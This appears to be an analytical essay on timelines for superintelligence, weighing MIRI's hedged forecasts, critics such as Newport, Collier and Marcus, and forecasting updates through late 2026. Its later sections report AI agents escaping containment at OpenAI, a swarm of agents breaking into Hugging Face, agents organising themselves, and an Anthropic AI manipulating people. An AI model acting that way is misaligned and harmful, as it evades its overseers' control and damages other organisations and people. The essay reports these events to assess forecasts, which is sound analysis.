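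These figures have to be weighed against the harm a halt would do, including delayed medicines and lost income. That harm also depends on timing. If superintelligence is fifty years away, halting today would give up decades of useful AI that could have been developed safely. Preparing a treaty would do much less harm, so a low probability could justify preparing one without justifying an immediate halt. Many people also distrust multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to rely on that method if they think the near-term chance is substantial. MIRI appears to think it is, judging by its published ranges.

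### A refusal still implies a distribution

Anyone who demands a halt now is acting on some view of how likely superintelligence is to arrive in each of the coming years. If they decline to state that view, they still hold it, but other people can't check it as easily. Yudkowsky partly accepted this in 2021, when he wrote that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

Around the time the book came out, commenters on Buck Shlegeris's LessWrong post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* argued about whether that remark counts as a prediction. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the 2050 median in Ajeya Cotra's report as plainly absurd in retrospect. A critic replied that he had the report's year wrong and that it was "bad manners" to attack other people's clear predictions when he hadn't publicly made any himself. Another commenter agreed with some of the criticism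 but defended him by quoting the 2021 remark, which they considered a fairly unambiguous prediction, with a median no later than 2045 and probably closer to 2040.

In a further reply, the commenter accepted 2040 for the sake of argument and pointed out that it would still differ little from Cotra's report. The report gave about a 25 percent chance by 2040, and a median of 2040 means 50 percent, a small disagreement by the standards of AI forecasting. The commenter later withdrew the questions, saying they were written in annoyance, but the arithmetic is sound. Martin Randall, another LessWrong commenter, has made the related complaint that 2050 was "a median with wide error bars, not a schedule". The single most likely year in the report was 2040.

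Others in the thread argued about hindsight. One commenter said that calling an error obvious afterwards shouldn't persuade anyone, but that a prediction made in advance and specific enough to grade would be different. Another thought it was legitimate for Yudkowsky to ask what habits of thought had led people to the error, so that they could avoid it next time.

The defender was right that Yudkowsky had committed himself to something, since AGI in 2070 would count against him. But his remark was too loose to earn him much credit over Cotra, and certainly not enough to justify the scorn. He does seem to have been right about the direction, and Cotra has since moved her median to the early 2030s, though for a somewhat less demanding milestone.

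People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right about Cotra's method. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's 2021 critique was aimed at assumptions the report didn't make. In a later essay, read aloud in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits the report with foreseeing the current AI boom and the importance of scale. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing power AGI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. If both are right, the report was much more useful for predicting what would drive progress than for predicting when AGI would arrive.

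The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to state a wide distribution and plan for all of it. In *Broad Timelines*, he points out that even Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI to transform the world soon, spreads his probabilities widely, with 28 percent on the current US presidential term, 35 percent on the next, 13 percent on the one after that, and 24 percent on later years. Ord thinks policymakers need the partial evidence that exists and shouldn't have to wait until it is conclusive. When a reader objected that friends find a range "pathetically vague", Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That answer doesn't predict a single year, so it avoids most of what Yudkowsky dislikes about timelines, and people could still check it against events.

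### What "surprised" might mean in numbers

MIRI said it would be surprised if superintelligence took more than twenty years to arrive, and that statement can be turned into a distribution of this kind. This is an illustration, not Yudkowsky's forecast. Suppose "surprised" means that MIRI gives superintelligence an 85 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and suppose the chance is the same every year until it arrives. If the yearly chance is *q*, the probability of twenty years without superintelligence is (1 − *q*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.15 gives a *q* of about 9 percent. The table shows the results for this and two other readings of "surprised".

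| Chance within 20 years | Yearly chance | Median wait | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 7.7 percent | 8.6 years | 15 percent | 33 percent |
| 85 percent | 9.0 percent | 7.3 years | 17 percent | 38 percent |
| 90 percent | 10.9 percent | 6.0 years | 21 percent | 44 percent |

On any of these readings, a statement that seems to be only about how late superintelligence might arrive also implies a substantial chance of it arriving within five years. That fits MIRI's remark that it would not be surprised by two or five years. That chance would also be high enough to support the case for acting now, without anyone naming a year.

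The weakest assumption is that the yearly chance stays constant. MIRI expects growing investment to speed up progress, which suggests the yearly chance should rise. If the 85 percent is instead spread evenly over the twenty years, the median wait is almost 12 years, and the chance of arrival within two years falls to between 8 and 9 percent. The shape of the distribution affects these figures more than whether "surprised" means 80 or 90 percent.

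If the yearly chance stays constant, the expected wait also never gets shorter. After a year without superintelligence, the median is still 7.3 years away. So MIRI can keep republishing its ranges without contradicting itself, although a long run of uneventful years should eventually make it question whether the yearly chance was ever as high as 9 percent.

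## Did critics think superintelligence was near, and what has happened since?

Few of the reviewers who discussed timing in autumn 2025 thought superintelligence was close. Some doubted that current methods could produce it, and others complained that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't explained how anyone would build it. By early December 2026, nearly fifteen months after publication, nobody had. But AI had improved much faster than the most sceptical reviewers expected, and some forecasters had moved their predicted dates for superintelligence earlier.

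### Reviewers who saw no route to it

Newport, who had complained that Yudkowsky never said how anyone would build a superintelligence, compared the argument to an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference about the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker was so sure that cloned dinosaurs were coming soon. Newport thought that people worried about AI used to ask what would happen *if* someone built a superintelligence, and that after ChatGPT they began asking what would happen *when* someone did. He saw no good argument for the change.

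He did consider their usual answer, that engineers only need to build an AI slightly smarter than themselves, and it will then build a smarter one, and so on. He called this a sleight of hand, because nobody knew how to make an AI that could build cutting-edge systems on its own. The best coding models of the time, he wrote, struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demos. Critics gave other reasons for doubting that superintelligence was near, but this one was the easiest to check later.

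Ezra Klein had asked Yudkowsky about critics like Newport, who thought progress was stalling well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he "had to tell these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport took this to mean that newcomers weren't entitled to an opinion. A safety researcher who commented on Newport's blog offered a more plausible reading, that many newcomers know only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, so they assume that if LLMs can't reach superintelligence, nothing can. Yudkowsky had been thinking about AI since long before LLMs and expected researchers to find another method if this one failed. That fits his guess that superintelligence might need up to two more big innovations, but it doesn't indicate how long those would take.

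Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement, has long argued that LLMs are not close to AGI, partly because they cope badly with problems unlike those in their training data. He advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss," in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short note introducing his review. The physicist Max Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, and the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. Marcus thought the truth lay somewhere in between. Ian Leslie, writing in the Observer, wasn't convinced that superintelligence was imminent either.

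Reed Albergotti of Semafor wrote in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025) that AI models were too unpredictable for companies to use for anything very important. Unless a breakthrough changed that, he expected investment to slow or dry up, which would presumably delay superintelligence.

Albergotti also complained that there was "really no way to disprove" the book's thesis. The startup Mechanize made a similar charge in its essay on unfalsifiable doom. They have a point about timing, because the book's main claim is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, and a year in which nobody does can't count against it. But people can still test the reasoning behind the claim, for example by checking whether companies are getting better at controlling what their systems try to do.

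### Collier on sudden jumps

Clara Collier worries about superintelligence and didn't claim it was far away, but she doubted there would be a "fast takeoff", a sharp jump from AI that is worse than people at most mental work to AI that is far better. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, she wrote that many safety researchers expected AI to match or exceed human intelligence soon if progress continued at its current rate. By her count, the book covered fast takeoff in two sentences of its introduction and never defended the idea. Yet she thought its argument needed a fast takeoff, because the claim that humanity gets only one try assumes that today's AIs can teach us almost nothing about the dangerous one. Yudkowsky, who had read an earlier version of her essay, replied that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff.

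Collier's evidence was a prediction Yudkowsky had made years before, that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein. She wrote that AI had since spent plenty of time there, and that its progress had been fast but had followed fairly predictable scaling laws. In 2008 Yudkowsky had pictured AIs written by hand and had little faith in neural networks, which he later admitted was a mistake. Collier noted that neural networks had since taken over the field without changing his conclusions at all. She called both authors "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they don't revise their beliefs in light of new evidence.

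Collier was right about the pace of AI up to 2025. One of the authors, probably Soares, had admitted as much to Sam Harris, saying he hadn't expected the current stage to last so long. Her charge that they never update their views is harder to assess, because somebody who expected superintelligence to be deadly whatever its design would have no reason to change that view when the design changed. Collier anticipated this reply and asked why, if the design doesn't matter, they spent so much of the book on how companies train today's models.

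### People who accepted the danger but expected a longer wait

The safety researcher on Newport's blog agreed with Newport that LLMs would not lead to superintelligence and that it wouldn't arrive within five years. But he thought a 50-50 chance within twenty years was reasonable, and that anyone 95 percent sure it would take longer was far too confident. He argued that human brains do things LLMs can't, that they must use some method researchers could discover and run on chips, faster and at a larger scale, and that twenty years is long enough for several new kinds of AI to appear. He compared the situation to tens of thousands of experts spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Even if the sceptics among them expected it to take fifteen years rather than five, he thought it would make good sense to discuss fences.

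He and MIRI disagree less than it seems. MIRI would be surprised if superintelligence took more than twenty years to arrive, while he puts the chance of that at about 50%, and both want people to start preparing now.

Another commenter also accepted that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, but thought that forecasts of a 50 percent chance within twenty years were mostly guesswork. Like MIRI, this commenter pointed to the long delays in self-driving cars and fusion power. The commenter wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence but not on stronger LLMs, because many experts doubt that the next upgrade could turn one into a superintelligence. Much of the practical dispute with the book is about whether it could. People who think it might will want to stop all upgrades, but those who expect ten more safe ones will think a ban gives up something valuable for very little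 protection.

A LessWrong commenter worried instead that people warning about AI would lose credibility if five to fifteen years passed without a superintelligence. There was already some evidence for this in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), which brought up Yudkowsky's old forecast about nanotechnology alongside Malthus's population disaster and the Y2K computer bug. The reviewer got the forecast slightly wrong, since Yudkowsky gave 2010 as the latest date for the technology to arrive, not for it to destroy humanity. The reviewer also conceded that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Yudkowsky gave no date at the launch, so critics won't be able to quote one against him later, but readers who came away expecting the end soon may not remember that.

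### Mathematics, code and escaped agents

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that AI had produced no brilliant original mathematics, but that stopped being true within about a year. OpenAI followed its September 2026 solution to a Millennium Prize problem with 372 more results on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called that day surely one of the biggest in the history of mathematics.

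One of the results was a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find better approximate solutions than a standard technique already gives. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. She found the paper horribly written. The proof depended on a new way of encoding information, which she called "some alien craziness". Because the encoding resembled neither of the usual ones, it would be hard to describe the proof as a rearrangement of what people already knew.

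The events of that summer did not change some sceptics' minds. In September, Gebru and Bender (2026) published *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?"), an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argued that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked, a claim that the October results make very hard to defend. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Gebru and Bender argued that this scandal was really about poor security. Poor security helps explain how the agents got in, but not why they tried. They also argued that talk of runaway models lets companies blame their own failures on their products. That is a good point about responsibility, but it has no bearing on how soon superintelligence might come.

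Newport's description of coding models also went out of date quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Albergotti had said investment would dry up if the models didn't become more useful, but they did, so his prediction was never tested.

In another post, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when warning signs appeared, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, conspiring to hack websites and solving Millennium Prize problems. They would have called it wildly implausible for a superintelligence to take over without such signs. Aaronson thinks the signs have now come, and he has no patience with people who respond by choosing a new sign to wait for.

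The events of 2026 made it harder to argue that AI was stalling, but they also weakened the book's case that humanity would get no clear warning. Collier had written that even AI 2027 expected AIs to become more capable and power-seeking over several years, giving people plenty of chances to catch them at it. People did catch OpenAI's agents, and as far as anyone knows the agents did no lasting harm. Soares has said the incident gave him hope for that reason. Governments may still not act on the warning.

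### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Whether AI is speeding up its own development matters more for timing than any single achievement, because MIRI expects runaway progress. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited one model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements seem to conflict, but AI could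 have helped a lot with the latest models without yet changing the long-run trend.

The strongest evidence for a speed-up is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived their factor of 1.7 from this estimate, apparently by raising 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. The same calculation with METR's outer figures puts the speed-up due to AI anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4.

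The AI Futures Project changed its mind abruptly. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. At that point Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November the whole group had moved to 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They tried several ways of estimating when AI could replace the researchers:

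| What the estimate assumes | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The boost that staff say AI gives their work keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each further gain on a general index of AI capability speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
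| The group's full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The close agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's figure or on what AI companies and their staff report about themselves. Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. Their own model had also just failed badly, and they hadn't worked out why. But several of the methods assume no further speed-up from automation, so they could also underestimate the pace of progress.

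On 22 November OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict text they haven't seen, in this case the company's own code. A second METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used this data to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Collier's remark about predictable scaling laws was fair when she wrote it, but progress at OpenAI, at least, has since been faster than the old trend. The analysis doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or human researchers had some very good ideas.

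By mid-November the change of mood had spread beyond AI forecasters. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on the military news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, wrote that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also wrote that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's rival in the 2021 Olympiad forecast, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

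Mowshowitz is more cautious. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are now overreacting, and many are making changes they should have made months earlier. He also points out that when growth is exponential, a small error in estimating its acceleration can move the predicted date a long way. His caution about the autumn's evidence seems right. Progress at Anthropic and OpenAI has very probably sped up, and AI is probably part of the reason, but a date of 2027 depends on a few months of noisy measurements.

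### What the authors said a year later

On 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's first anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post they wrote with Duncan Sabien. They gave away 1,000 e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". The title implies that the disaster they had described is a year closer, but doesn't indicate how far away it is.

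Their review of the year is mostly about AI agents. Ordinary programmers had begun handing agents software tasks that took hours. By March Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a nation-state. In May agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and in July they hacked other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an AI manipulated people to get what it wanted. They complain that OpenAI was slow to admit what had happened and that its first announcements greatly understated it. They also dwell on how the agents organised themselves, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality.

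In the book's fictional scenario, an AI escapes its lab and runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines. After the summer of 2026, that part of the story seems much less far-fetched. But an AI that can escape is still far short of one that could defeat everyone, and the escapes are poor evidence of how long the remaining progress would take.

None of the time ranges given around the book's launch has ended yet. Counting from August 2025, the "next year or two" that MIRI wouldn't rule out ends in August 2027, and its two decades end in 2045. The AI companies' two to three years end in late 2027 at the earliest.

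In October 2026, Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic, asked Soares on a podcast whether he saw a better than even chance that humans won't be around in ten years. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as answering, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point". Since Soares expects superintelligence to be the cause, he must think it will more likely than not arrive before late 2036. Yudkowsky may not share this estimate.

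Soares's answer is much plainer than anything either man is known to have said during the launch, but it may not mean that he has changed his mind. If MIRI's twenty-year remark meant an 85 percent chance of superintelligence within that time, and the chance of it arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, stays the same, then the chance within ten years is 61 percent. If the 85 percent is spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance within ten is about 43 percent, and his answer would mean he now expects superintelligence sooner. The words "at this point" suggest he once thought there was more time. But he also told Thompson that he had stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years earlier, so he doubted he would reach old age long before the events of 2026.
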